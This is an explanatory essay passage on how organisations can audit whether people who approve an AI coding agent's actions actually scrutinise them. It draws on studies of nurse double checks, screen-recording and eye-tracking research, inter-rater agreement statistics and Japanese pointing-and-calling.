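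- **incomplete**, when the nurses left out at least one step
- **none**, when no second nurse checked the dose

Policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Of these, 3,296 (92.5%) received a primed check and only 36 (1.0%) an independent one. The remaining 231 (6.5%) received an incomplete check or none. If the form had offered only "double-checked" and "not double-checked", nurses would have appeared to follow the policy for 93.5% of doses, and two signatures on a chart would have given the same impression. The observers could tell primed checks from independent ones only because they listened to what the nurses told each other and had a separate category for each.

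Another member of the research team then compared the observed doses with the patients' charts without knowing how the nurses had checked them. This was better than the cockpit arrangement because knowledge of the check could not influence the error count. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except for timing. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher). The difference was not statistically significant, but the study could not rule out a moderate benefit.

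It also could not show whether independent checks work, because there were too few to analyse separately. Earlier studies often neglected the distinction between independent and primed checks. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that only three reported whether and how they had told the two apart.

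Checks that nurses chose to make looked more useful. A double check was optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses requested one for 416. Those 416 doses had 29 errors per 100, significantly fewer than the 37 per 100 for the others. Nurses may have asked for help when they had a particular doubt. But they were also more likely to ask when they were not multitasking, which might itself reduce errors, although the analysis adjusted for this.

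*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), by Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, has since tested independent checking directly in a controlled experiment of 41 simulations. In each simulation, two nurses prepared medicines containing planted errors. Each pair did both single checks and double checks, in random order, with the two nurses working independently in the double checks. Independent double checks caught 77.7% of the errors and single checks 66.3%. After adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher with the double check.

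Independent double checking helped only experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% to 82.5%. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% with an independent double check, a difference that could be due to chance. These nurses also did worse as the first checker in a pair than alone. The researchers attribute this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. Independent checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

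Observation on the wards showed which kind of check nurses made, and the errors planted in the simulation showed what an independent check could achieve. Neither method could have answered both questions. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), an article that argues for ending mandatory double checks, reports that nurses in the simulation overwhelmingly said independent checks were not feasible on busy wards, so the simulation may show such checks at their best.

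When a company requires two people to approve an agent's riskier actions, the first reviewer can influence the second by saying, "It only clears the build folder, can you approve it too?" The log would contain two approvals whether or not the second reviewer checked the action independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse start from the original prescription and see the first nurse's result only after finishing. A second reviewer could similarly start from the user's original instructions and the command itself.

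### A form for one approval request

The form below is an invented, untested example for a coding agent. The observer completes it for every request, including uneventful ones.

| Item | Mark "yes" if, before the answer, ... |
|---|---|
| Displayed the whole request | every part of the command or proposed change appeared on the screen |
| Opened the changed file | the reviewer displayed the contents of the file that the action would run or alter (seeing its name in a list does not count) |
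| Scrolled to the end | the last line of that file, or of the displayed changes, appeared on the screen |
| Checked the target | the reviewer displayed details of the folder, recipient, branch or server that the action would affect |
| Asked the agent a question | the reviewer typed or spoke a question to the agent about this action |
| Heard a verdict first | a colleague or another AI model called the action safe before the reviewer had looked at it |
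| Did something else | the reviewer used a phone, worked in an unrelated window or discussed another matter while the request waited |

For each item, the observer can also mark "no", "not applicable" or "could not see". The observer records the reviewer's answer and the time of the request, so that an analyst can match the request to the interaction log. The observer also describes what happened in two or three sentences. In the cockpit audit, an analyst can use such a narrative to correct a wrong code later.

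Suppose the agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`, a 200-line script it has just downloaded. The reviewer opens the script, reads the first 40 lines, asks the agent why the script needs network access, and approves after the reply. The observer marks "yes" for opening the file and asking a question, and "no" for scrolling to the end. The log might show only "accept" and a one-minute wait. The form shows that the reviewer made some effort to check the request but approved 160 lines that never appeared on the screen.

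The form has no items such as "understood the command" or "reviewed carefully", because observers would have to guess. It also omits overall ratings like those in ICAO's specimen. Continental's own observers recorded more errors than the university's observers but gave similar ratings, which suggests that ratings may not reflect differences in counts.

"Not applicable" is for requests where a behaviour would make no sense, such as opening a file when the action involves none. The observer uses the narrative for cases where the behaviour was possible but unnecessary. For example, if a reviewer approves a script without opening it because they wrote it an hour earlier, the observer marks "no" for opening it and explains why in the narrative. Without that explanation, an analyst might mistake an expert's justified two-second approval for a careless one.

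An observer who follows a reviewer's screen from another room can fill in the form for each request as the reviewer handles it, without distracting the reviewer. The observers who watched nurses also entered each dose as they saw it given. Cockpit observers can complete their form after the flight, but nobody could remember fifty approval requests in the detail the form requires.

### Whether two observers record the same thing

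If one observer counts a preview of a file as opening it and another does not, their results will differ even when reviewers behave identically. To find such differences, two observers watch the same requests and complete the form separately. They must not confer, because one observer's answers could then influence the other's, as in a primed double check.

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of requests on which the observers gave the same mark. This can be misleading when nearly all the marks are "yes", because two people who marked "yes" almost every time would usually agree even if neither looked at the screen. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

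κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each observer marks "yes". Kappa is 1 when the observers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose observers A and B watch 100 approvals and mark whether the reviewer opened the changed file:

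| | B marks "yes" | B marks "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks "yes"** | 90 | 4 |
| **A marks "no"** | 4 | 2 |

The two observers agree on 92 of 100 approvals, so pₒ is 0.92. Each marks "yes" 94 times and "no" 6 times. By chance, both would mark "yes" in 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of cases and "no" in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, so pₑ is 0.8872. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29, which means the observers achieve only 29% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

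The low figure reflects a practical problem. The company probably wants to know about approvals where the reviewer did not open the file. At least one observer marked "no" on ten approvals, but both did so on only two of them. An analyst looking for the requests that people neglect would get a largely different list from each observer, even though both observers would report that reviewers opened the file 94% of the time.

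Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the observers had both marked "yes" on 46 approvals and "no" on 46, and disagreed on the other eight as before, agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. A low kappa may partly reflect the rarity of one answer, so an audit should also publish the full table. With so few "no" marks, the estimate of 0.29 is imprecise, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from just below 0 to 0.65. To narrow it, the observers would need to watch more approvals or choose sessions where unopened files are more common.

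In the nurse study, the researchers chose one observer as the standard and tested the others against that person until they agreed closely. Kappa exceeded 0.93 for the form of the medicine, such as tablet or liquid, and 0.76 for the kind of double check. The minimum was probably lower for double checks because an observer can read the form of a medicine from a label but has to follow a conversation to tell whether one nurse has primed another.

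For cockpit audits, the FAA relies instead on training and on later checks of each form. Those checks can correct the classification of an event that the observer described, but they can't add an event that the observer missed, which a second observer might have caught.

When kappa is low for an item on the approval form, the observers should review the requests they disagreed on. In the example, they might find that A counted a file as opened when it appeared in a preview pane, while B required a full window. They could agree that a preview counts if its text is legible, and add that to the definition. They should then test the revised definition on new sessions, since retesting on the same 100 approvals would partly measure how well they remembered the discussion.

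## Reviewing recordings of approval sessions

If two observers disagree about whether a reviewer opened a file, they can replay that part of the session recording, which they couldn't do after live shadowing. An organisation can also record many sessions and randomly sample approvals from them, while an observer beside the desk sees only the requests that happen to come up. If the observation form changes, coders can apply the new version to old recordings.

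An interaction log is much easier to search than a screen recording, but it holds only the events that the software was built to record, and some of these are ambiguous. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated working time from the messages that seven of its staff had typed to Claude Code. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) notes that some users have Claude Code start further agent sessions, and messages written by the model can then look like a person's. A check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes, so the effect was probably small. A screen recording would usually show whether a person had typed a message.

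Recordings miss whatever happens away from the recorded screen. A reviewer who reads a script on a second monitor, asks a colleague about it, or is on the phone appears to have done nothing. An observer in the room can therefore better judge the form's items on whether the reviewer heard a verdict first or was doing something else. A recording is better for checking whether the last line of a file appeared on the screen, which is easy to miss live.

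### Ten developers on video

*Beyond the Prompt* is a useful model because its coders sorted recorded activity into fourteen types and also marked each time a developer approved or rejected an agent's action. In March 2026, the study's ten experienced developers used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with an agent mode, to extend a web application for golf competitions. None of them had seen the application's roughly 67,000 lines of code before. They had up to two hours and 15 minutes for six tasks, and 136 automated tests measured how much of their work functioned. Developers could run the tests but not read them, and had to pass all the tests for one task before starting the next.

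The fourteen types of activity are "states", which last for some time. A developer is always in exactly one state, so the shares add up to the whole session. The scheme also has nine "events", which happen in an instant and which the coders counted. These are the codes closest to the work of a reviewer:

| Code | Kind | What the coder looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor agent execution | state | watching the agent edit files or run commands |
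| View Copilot response | state | reading the agent's reply or a preview of an edit |
| Review agent output | state | inspecting the agent's changes before accepting or rejecting them |
| View code | state | browsing, searching or reading source code |
| Idle | state | no visible activity related to the task |
| Approve agent action | event | approving a command or tool action that the agent requested |
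| Reject agent action | event | rejecting such a request |
| Reject diff | event | rejecting or reverting a proposed change |
| Undo agent step | event | rolling back something the agent did |

The other states cover reading the task, searching the web, inspecting the running application, using the browser's developer tools, writing prompts, writing code by hand, testing on the command line, configuring the agent and talking to the experimenter. The other events are switching modes, starting a new chat, stopping the agent, using a custom skill and checking token usage, a measure of how much text the model has processed.

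Two researchers coded some of the recordings separately, discussed their disagreements and added codes as needed. After fixing the scheme, they both coded the same 20% of the video and reached an agreement of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. They then divided the remaining recordings between them, so most of the video had only one coder. The 0.80 is for the whole scheme, so it gives little idea of how well they agreed on rare events such as rejections.

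For an audit of approvals, the scheme has two gaps. It has no state for reading an approval request, so a developer who studies a command before clicking would presumably count as monitoring the agent or viewing its response. The researchers also total activity over the whole session without keeping its order. The totals can show that a developer spent a tenth of the time reviewing output, but not whether any of that review came before a particular approval. They suggest using timestamps to link prompts and actions in future work, and an audit would need to do the same for approval requests.

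### Passing the tests without understanding the code

After each task, and when time ran out, an interviewer asked the developers how they had worked and how their solution functioned. Developers could earn up to 3 points for explaining their process and up to 4 for explaining their solution. Graders checked the explanation of the solution against the developer's submitted code, so a plausible description of how such features usually work was not enough. The maximum score for the first two tasks combined was 14.

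Three AI models graded every answer separately, and the majority decided the grade. Agreement was high, at 0.88 for the process and 0.81 for the solution. Whenever agreement fell below 0.80, the researchers had revised the grading rules and had the same answers graded again, so agreement on new answers might be lower.

Eight of the ten developers were in the same half of the group, upper or lower, for both test results and understanding. One of the other two passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored 0 for understanding, and said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at ..." This developer asked the agent to check its work in 29.5% of their prompts but rarely reviewed its output themselves. They would have been rated highly in an audit based on results, since the four developers who did well on both measures passed an average of 104.5 tests.

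The score of zero may be too low. A developer gets no points for the process only if they name no action they took on the task. The records of this session show that the developer started nine new chats and stopped the agent nine times, so they had plenty to describe. A terse interview may explain part of the score, though the developer's own admission supports the rest.

The other exception passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding. This developer watched the agent for 38% of the session and often tested on the command line, but had source code open for only 0.7% of the time. An observer who looked only at opened files would have rated this developer among the least careful. The four developers who did well on both measures also had the code open for little of their time, 1.5% on average. Those who did badly on both had it open for 7.7%, although one person accounts for most of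 that. They also spent more time than the others reviewing the agent's output.

Ten people are far too few to show that reading code is useless, and struggling developers have more reason to read it. But the two exceptions are a good reason to ask reviewers questions as well as watch them, because neither the test results nor the time spent on code would have identified who understood the work.

The study also counts requests for the agent to check its work separately from checks that people make themselves. Developers with low understanding scores asked the agent to verify its work in 21.9% of prompts, compared with 15.2% for those with high scores. The approval form should likewise record "asked the agent a question" and "opened the changed file" separately. A combined diligence score could make a reviewer who only asked the agent whether a command was safe look half as careful as one who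 also opened the changed file.

### How METR labelled 143 hours of video

Recordings of ordinary work can be coded in the same way as the laboratory session in *Beyond the Prompt*. In METR's study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers recorded their screens while they worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. The productivity results concern tools that are now long out of date, but the labelling of the recordings still shows what it takes to code video on this scale.

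METR had people label 128 recordings totalling 143 hours, or 29% of all the hours the developers worked. The labellers had to be able to program and to know Cursor, the AI code editor that most of the developers used. They noted what the developer was doing in each video, with start and end times accurate to about ten seconds, and gave each stretch one of 27 detailed labels. These included "reading code", "waiting on generation" and "reading generation", which meant reviewing what the AI had suggested. Labellers who could not tell what was happening were to write "unknown" instead of guessing.

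To keep the labels accurate, METR told labellers that it would check one submission in ten against its own answers and pay a $250 bonus for sufficiently accurate timing. This encourages care, but comparing labels with a single checker's answers is a weaker test than inter-rater agreement because it can miss a vaguely defined category.

Just watching 143 hours of recordings once at normal speed would take more than three and a half 40-hour weeks. Becker and colleagues dropped recordings in which a developer had used AI against the rules, those that were faulty for more than 10% of their length, and those whose length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. That left 74 recordings totalling 84 hours, so about two fifths of the labelled video was left out of the results on how developers spent their time. An organisation could save some of this effort by checking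 recordings for faults before labelling them.

The labelled sample was not random either. Labellers started with the shortest recordings so they could finish more, and many developers did not record small corrections made after a colleague's review. Becker and colleagues warn that both may have biased the estimates. An audit that started with short sessions might similarly miss how people review after several hours of work.

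The recordings also give some idea of how far to trust developers' accounts of their own reviewing. In the exit survey, 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code they used. In the recordings where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. These figures are compatible, since a short change takes little time to read and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions. To test the survey answer, a labeller would have to compare the lines each developer accepted with the lines that had appeared on the screen.

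Visible rule-breaking was easier to assess from video. Labellers reviewed 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden and found three in which the developer had used it, at least once apparently by accident.

METR's labels, however, are too coarse for studying approvals. Under the instructions, a stretch counted as "writing code" if the developer wrote for more than half of it, and reading got its own label only if it lasted more than about 30 seconds. These rules are sensible for measuring how people divide up an afternoon, but a reviewer's twelve-second look at a file before approving a command would be counted as part of the surrounding activity. Coders need to examine the moments around each request closely to catch such a look, but they can skip most of the rest. If an hour of work contains ten requests and each needs three minutes of video, a coder watches half an hour.

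### Reviewers who are doing something else

Recordings have become harder to interpret since 2025 because developers increasingly leave their agents to work alone. In August 2025, METR began a second productivity study, with 57 developers. METR (2026) reported in February that some of them struggled to say how long a task had taken because they often did unrelated work while they waited for the agent. It considered the times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, which many developers now do, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.

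Suppose an agent asks at 14:02:10 for permission to delete the build folder with `rm -rf build`. The reviewer is busy with a second agent in another window and returns at 14:07:40. They list the folder's contents at 14:07:46 and approve at 14:07:58. A log that includes waiting times would give 5 minutes and 48 seconds for this request, which looks like long deliberation. The recording shows that the reviewer spent 18 seconds on it, 12 of them with the list on the screen.

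A coder can also make the opposite mistake. The reviewer may have opened the build folder for another reason while working with the second agent and seen that it held nothing of value. A coder who started the video at 14:07:40 would miss this and might record the approval as hasty.

A scheme like the one in *Beyond the Prompt*, in which a developer is always in exactly one state, fits this situation badly. If two agents run side by side on one screen, the coder has to decide which one the developer is monitoring, often from the cursor position alone. Coding each request separately is safer, with a note of when it appeared, when its window came to the front, and when the reviewer answered. This requires recording the whole screen, not only the agent's window, even though the recording will then also capture private messages and passwords.

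### Whether AI models can code the recordings

Since labelling takes so long, an organisation may want to use an AI model that can interpret video for it. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models are fairly good at recognising what happens on a screen but much less reliable at judging a person's state of mind. None of the tests described here involved approval requests.

The best results are for simple actions in a familiar program. In *The Invisible Mentor*, Yan, Head and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still images from 25 recordings of people doing 14 short tasks in Excel, such as inserting a row or renaming a sheet. The model identified the actions with an F1 score of about 90%, which means it found most of the real actions and reported few that did not happen.

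The model received one image every five seconds, and most of its errors involved quick or visually small changes. It missed the change in 58% of the sessions where people made text bold. In a pilot test, taking one image every ten seconds often missed brief pop-up messages, while taking one per second made the model report the same action repeatedly and raised the processing time for an hour of video from 6 minutes to nearly 41. A click on "approve" can take less than a second, so a model given images this way might miss it. Reviewers can avoid this by taking the time of each answer from the log and giving the model closely spaced images from just before it.

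*Single-agent vs. Multi-agents for Automated Video Analysis of On-Screen Collaborative Learning Behaviors* (Peng and Feng, 2026) measured separately how well models recognise the program on the screen and what the person is doing in it. The 507 clips, each 20 seconds long, showed students working with AI tools, web pages and shared documents. Single models reached F1 scores of up to 0.94 for the program but only 0.68 to 0.71 for the action. Systems that analysed the video in several steps and also tracked the cursor reached up to 0.975 for the program and 0.79 for the action. Two human coders agreed almost perfectly on the same clips (kappa of 0.945), so the actions were not especially ambiguous to people.

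The models had trouble distinguishing students who highlighted text as they read from students who only scrolled, and they sometimes invented details. Peng and Feng's scheme counts highlighting as active engagement and scrolling as passive, so a small error about the cursor could change the conclusion about a student's engagement.

Models did even worse when they had to name a person's state directly. In *GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 54 beginners recorded 67.5 hours of work in programs such as Photoshop and PowerPoint while thinking aloud. The researchers used this commentary to label each clip with one of nine states, including confident action, exploration, frustration and waiting. Eight models then had to choose the right label from images alone. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 44.6% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

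The same model identified what the person was trying to do in 71.4% of clips. It only had to choose among four descriptions, so guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, and the result doesn't show that intentions are easier to see than states. The most common error with states was to classify frustration or a search for a fault as purposeful action or exploration. A model that makes this error might record a reviewer as thorough when they are scrolling up and down a script they can't follow.

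*SERUM* (Phu, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labelled actions and intentions in 61 online videos, some of them of people writing code. Five colleagues then judged 180 of the labels, and by majority vote 88.3% were accurate. But the judges agreed with each other only weakly (alpha of 0.40), and the share of labels that each accepted ranged from 76% to 93%. They also rated the intentions as slightly more accurate than the actions, although only actions are visible. Because nobody had asked the people in the videos what they intended, the 88.3% measures how plausible the labels seemed to observers. It looks much better than Yang and colleagues' result, but they compared their models' answers with labels based on what people had said at the time.

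Newer models have surpassed the ones all these systems used and would probably recognise actions better, but they still could not detect an intention that left no trace on the screen. For now, it is sensible to have a model find the places in a recording where a file or folder appeared, and a person confirm them and fill in the rest of the form. Before relying on a model for this, an organisation should compare the model's marks with those of two human coders, item by item, on its own recordings. *Beyond the Prompt* used three recent models to code prompts and grade explanations, but two people coded the video.

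### Reviewing one recorded approval

The following procedure is a suggestion drawn from these studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It uses the observation form for approval requests and the build folder example.

1. Draw the approval at random from the log. Do not tell the coder what happened after the command ran, because someone who knows that a deletion went wrong will find it hard to judge the preceding seconds fairly.
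2. On the same day, have someone other than the coder question the reviewer, before either of them sees the recording. What was the command going to do? What did you check? What would have made you refuse? *Beyond the Prompt* proposes similar questions for code review, such as asking a developer to predict how the code will handle an unusual case, but has not tried them in everyday work.
3. Find the click in the video and compare its time with the log. If the two clocks differ by four seconds, correct for this before matching anything else.
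4. Note when the request appeared, when its window came to the front and when the reviewer answered. For the build folder, these times are 14:02:10, 14:07:40 and 14:07:58.
5. Go back to the reviewer's last instruction to the agent, or to the plan they agreed on, and watch from there at normal speed. The reviewer may have checked the folder before the request arrived.
6. Replay the part from the request to the click slowly and fill in the form, with a time beside every "yes" so that others can find the place. Here the coder marks "yes" for checking the target, at 14:07:46, and "not applicable" for opening the changed file.
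7. Mark "could not see" wherever the recording can't settle an item. If the reviewer has a second monitor that was not recorded, a "no" for opening a file would be a guess.
8. Once the form is complete, watch what follows until the reviewer accepts the finished work or the session ends. Record later checks separately, since they can make up for a quick approval only if the action was reversible.
9. Have a second person code a share of the approvals independently, for instance the 20% used in *Beyond the Prompt*, and keep both original forms after the coders have settled their differences.
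10. Compare the reviewer's answers with the command and the folder, then write down the result without going beyond the evidence. "Listed the folder's contents for 12 seconds before approving, and could later name what was in it" is a finding that another coder can check. If the reviewer says they also looked at the folder on the second monitor, enter that as their statement and leave the mark at "could not see".

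## What behaviour can reveal about a mental check

A recording can show that a reviewer had a folder's contents on the screen for 12 seconds before approving its deletion, but not what the reviewer thought during those seconds. The main theoretical objection to observing reviewers starts from this gap:

1. Scrutiny includes a comparison, made in thought, between what an action would do and what it is for.
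2. An observer sees only behaviour, such as clicks, scrolling, eye movements and speech.
3. Any behaviour that accompanies such a comparison can also occur without it.
4. Observation therefore cannot confirm that a reviewer scrutinised an action.

The first premise follows from the definition of scrutiny. A programmer can have the computer do part of the comparison, such as listing every file in the folder that has no backup, but still has to take in the list and act on it. The second premise holds for any observer. The third holds for most single acts. People open files out of habit, and one developer in *Beyond the Prompt* passed most of the tests without understanding the code.

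Observation can provide evidence of scrutiny even if it cannot prove that scrutiny occurred. A behaviour is stronger evidence the more often it occurs with scrutiny than without. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers scrutinise half of the actions they approve. They open the changed file in 90% of the approvals they scrutinise and 45% of the others. Scrutiny then occurred in 67% of the approvals where the reviewer opened the file and 15% of those where the reviewer did not. An unopened file therefore moves the estimate further from the initial 50% than an opened one does.

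Observation is better at showing that a reviewer did not check an action than that they did, because some behaviour leaves almost no room for a check. A reviewer who approves an unfamiliar 40-line command half a second after it appears cannot have read it. Someone who never opens the only file that shows a command's effect lacks the information to judge it. However, no behaviour guarantees that the reviewer made a comparison.

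A refusal with a specific reason comes closest to confirming that a reviewer made a mental check. If a reviewer refuses to let an agent delete a folder because it contains the team's handwritten parser, they evidently found the relevant fact, compared it with the purpose of the deletion and acted on the result. But refusals are rare, and they reveal little about whether the same person checks the actions they approve.

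### The expert who already knows the file

A programmer who wrote setup.py in the morning can scrutinise the command `python3 setup.py` that afternoon without opening the file. If a reviewer approves a command without opening the file it runs, that rules out scrutiny only if the reviewer had no other way of knowing the file's contents.

Observers can often check this by comparing when the file last changed with when the reviewer last saw it. If the agent rewrote setup.py at 13:50 and the programmer last had it open at 11:00, the programmer's memory of it is out of date. The approval then counts as unscrutinised, unless the programmer saw the changes elsewhere, for example in a diff. If the file has not changed since 11:00, the observer cannot tell and should leave the question open.

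Experts also weaken the statistical evidence. If reviewers know many files by heart and so open only 60% of those they scrutinise, an unopened file lowers the estimated chance of scrutiny from 50% to 42%, rather than to 15% as before. A company will learn little from counting unopened files if its reviewers mostly approve scripts they wrote themselves, and much more if the scripts come from strangers.

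Even an expert may miss a changed word in a familiar command. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people attending to one thing fail to notice something else that is unexpected but fully visible. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, a difference that could be due to chance.

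*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the larger studies, in which experts did better. During a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. This might be because a gun is exactly what an officer should look out for, although Ekelund and colleagues found no clear sign that such relevance matters. Since a third of the experienced officers still missed the gun, an observer can't assume that the programmer would have caught a dangerous change to a familiar command.

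### Eye tracking

An eye tracker estimates many times a second where on the screen a person is looking. Unlike the observation form, it can distinguish a file the reviewer looked at from one that only appeared on the screen.

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used an eye tracker to record where 28 people, most of them students, looked as they checked and repaired code written by GitHub Copilot. The code contained 12 bugs across three small Java projects. The tracker took 60 readings a second, and software matched each reading to the word or symbol at that position. A gaze that stayed on the same word for more than 200 milliseconds counted as a fixation, a pause that researchers usually treat as a sign of attention.

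Tang and colleagues told a randomly chosen half of the participants that an AI had written the code. These participants fixed 57.7% of the bugs, and the others fixed 44.6%. Because the groups were random, knowing this probably helped, though the difference is only just statistically significant.

In Tang and colleagues' study, participants' eye movements were a poor guide to who would fix the bugs. Those who knew about the AI spent slightly more time looking at the code relative to the comments, but the difference may be due to chance. The correlation between this ratio and success in fixing bugs was 0.103, so the ratio accounted for about 1% of the variation in success and could not have been used to pick out the careful participants. Time spent looking at the faulty lines might have predicted success better.

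A more serious difficulty is that people can look straight at something without noticing it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, researchers asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review that describes the experiment, 20 of the radiologists did not report the gorilla. They had spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

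The gorilla experiment does not show that radiologists are bad at their job, because finding gorillas is not part of it. Hults and colleagues also caution that many medical studies do not clearly separate inattentional blindness from other reasons for missing things. But they describe a study with more practical consequences, which used brain scans of 60 patients known to have a certain kind of lesion. Neuroradiologists doing routine readings missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists looking for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

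A reviewer checking a command for typing mistakes may look at the same words for the same time as one checking for signs that data will leave the company. Eye tracking cannot then distinguish the two checks, although only the second is likely to catch a leak.

Long looks at code are also ambiguous. Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis (2025), in *GazeCopilot*, built a system that had Copilot rewrite code when a developer's eye movements suggested difficulty. They treated long fixations as a sign of deep processing and also of complex or unclear code. In an audit, the same fixations could come from a reviewer who is being thorough or one who is lost. Elfares and colleagues also note that experienced programmers jump between blocks of code and don't need to read line by line. A rule requiring reviewers to look at every line would therefore fail some of the best reviewers.

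Eye tracking is better at showing that a reviewer did not check something than at showing that they did. If an agent asks to send a file to an unfamiliar address and the reviewer's eyes never reach that address, the reviewer almost certainly did not check it. The form would still record that the whole request appeared on the screen.

A reviewer who knows they are expected to look at a file can rest their eyes on it while thinking about something else. Eye-tracking equipment can also change the work. Tang and colleagues' participants calibrated the tracker before each task, avoided large head movements and read enlarged text in a closed room. Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues (2026), in *GAZEAIDE*, present a less intrusive tool that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer views and for how long. The tool also stores the text on the screen so that the developer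 can replay what they looked at. They describe it as a research prototype and give no figures for its accuracy, which would have to be high to distinguish one line of a command from the next.

### Pointing and calling

Japanese railway workers deliberately make part of a check visible and audible. *JR gestures* (The Japan Times, 2008) gives the example of a worker who has to make sure that a valve is open. The worker looks at the valve and calls out "Valve open!", then points to it with an exaggerated movement and calls "OK!" A guide from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare adds a pause before the last call, in which the worker raises the pointing hand to the ear and considers whether everything is in order before bringing the hand down. An observer can see the worker pause but can't see whether the worker is considering the question.

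The technique seems to reduce mistakes. In a 1994 experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, which the ministry's guide reports, people who took no special steps pressed the wrong button 2.38% of the time. The error rate was 1.0% when they only called, 0.75% when they only pointed and 0.38% when they did both, an 84% reduction. The task was simple, so reviewers judging a shell command would probably improve less.

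Pointing may help partly by keeping the eyes in place. In *Does Finger Pointing Toward Drug Names Prevent Confusion Between Similar Names* (Mitobe and Higuchi, 2016), 16 people searched lists of four drug names. When they pointed, they looked at each name longer and more often. They also made fewer errors, but only when the list had just one name similar to the target.

Pointing and calling therefore changes the check as well as making it visible. A company that introduced it only during an audit would measure better reviews than its staff normally carry out.

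The gestures can also continue after the person has stopped checking. In an undergraduate thesis at Osaka University, *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響* (2017), Kajita recorded separately whether participants pointed, called, and turned their faces towards the text they were supposed to check. Under time pressure, they kept pointing and calling to the end, but in the second half they no longer always looked at the text. Kajita suggests that they may have skipped this deliberately to save time. An observer who counted only gestures and calls would have recorded complete checks. Pointing and calling still reduced errors under time pressure in Kajita's first experiment, so a hurried version may be better than none.

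Calls can also fail when people take the words from the plan instead of from the object in front of them. *Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* describes a hospital where the surgical team had to confirm the patient's identity and the side of the operation aloud before the first cut. Eighteen months after the hospital introduced this check, a team agreed that the operation was on the left and that they had prepared the left side, so an audio recording of the check would not have revealed a problem. They had actually prepared the right side, and the surgeon cut there. A senior surgeon noticed the mistake before anyone had opened the skull.

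Workers may also skip pointing and calling altogether. For *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, a master's thesis at the same university, Hamaguchi (2021) watched a building site in Osaka from 9:30 to 15:00. Workers carried out 70 tasks that required pointing and calling in that time, and Hamaguchi never saw them do it. Every worker who answered a questionnaire there and at sites in Fukushima knew the technique, and about 70% had been trained in it. They rated their own practice at 2.6 out of 5, which is low but well above what Hamaguchi saw in Osaka. Their most common explanations were that others didn't do it, that they were in a hurry and that the job was short. All three would apply equally well to approving a command.

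Hamaguchi then trained the workers and had supervisors praise those who used the technique and scold those who did not. At the Osaka site, where Hamaguchi also observed and coached, workers used it in about 90% of cases six weeks after the training and around 60% about two weeks after the experiment ended.

The New York subway uses a version that is harder to perform without checking. Before opening the doors, the conductor has to point at a striped board on the platform, which is opposite the conductor's window only if the train has stopped in the right place. Flight Safety Australia's *Point it, call it, get it right* quotes the operator as saying that the number of wrongly positioned trains fell by 57% within two years. The figure has no comparison group, but the design is sensible because the gesture depends on the train's position, which is what the conductor is supposed to check.

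A reviewer could place the cursor on the path in a deletion command and read it aloud from the screen, character by character if necessary. This is hard to do without looking at the path, whereas anyone can say "build folder, OK" from memory. Reading the path aloud still would not show that the reviewer had considered whether to delete the folder.

### Thinking aloud

Reviewers can also say what they are thinking as they work, which sometimes reveals where a review failed. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company were encouraged to think aloud while using the agent.

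One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. A participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." On a silent recording, the participant would have seemed to have missed the problem. The remark shows that they noticed it and understood why it mattered but did not let it affect their answer, so training people to look harder would not help in such a case.

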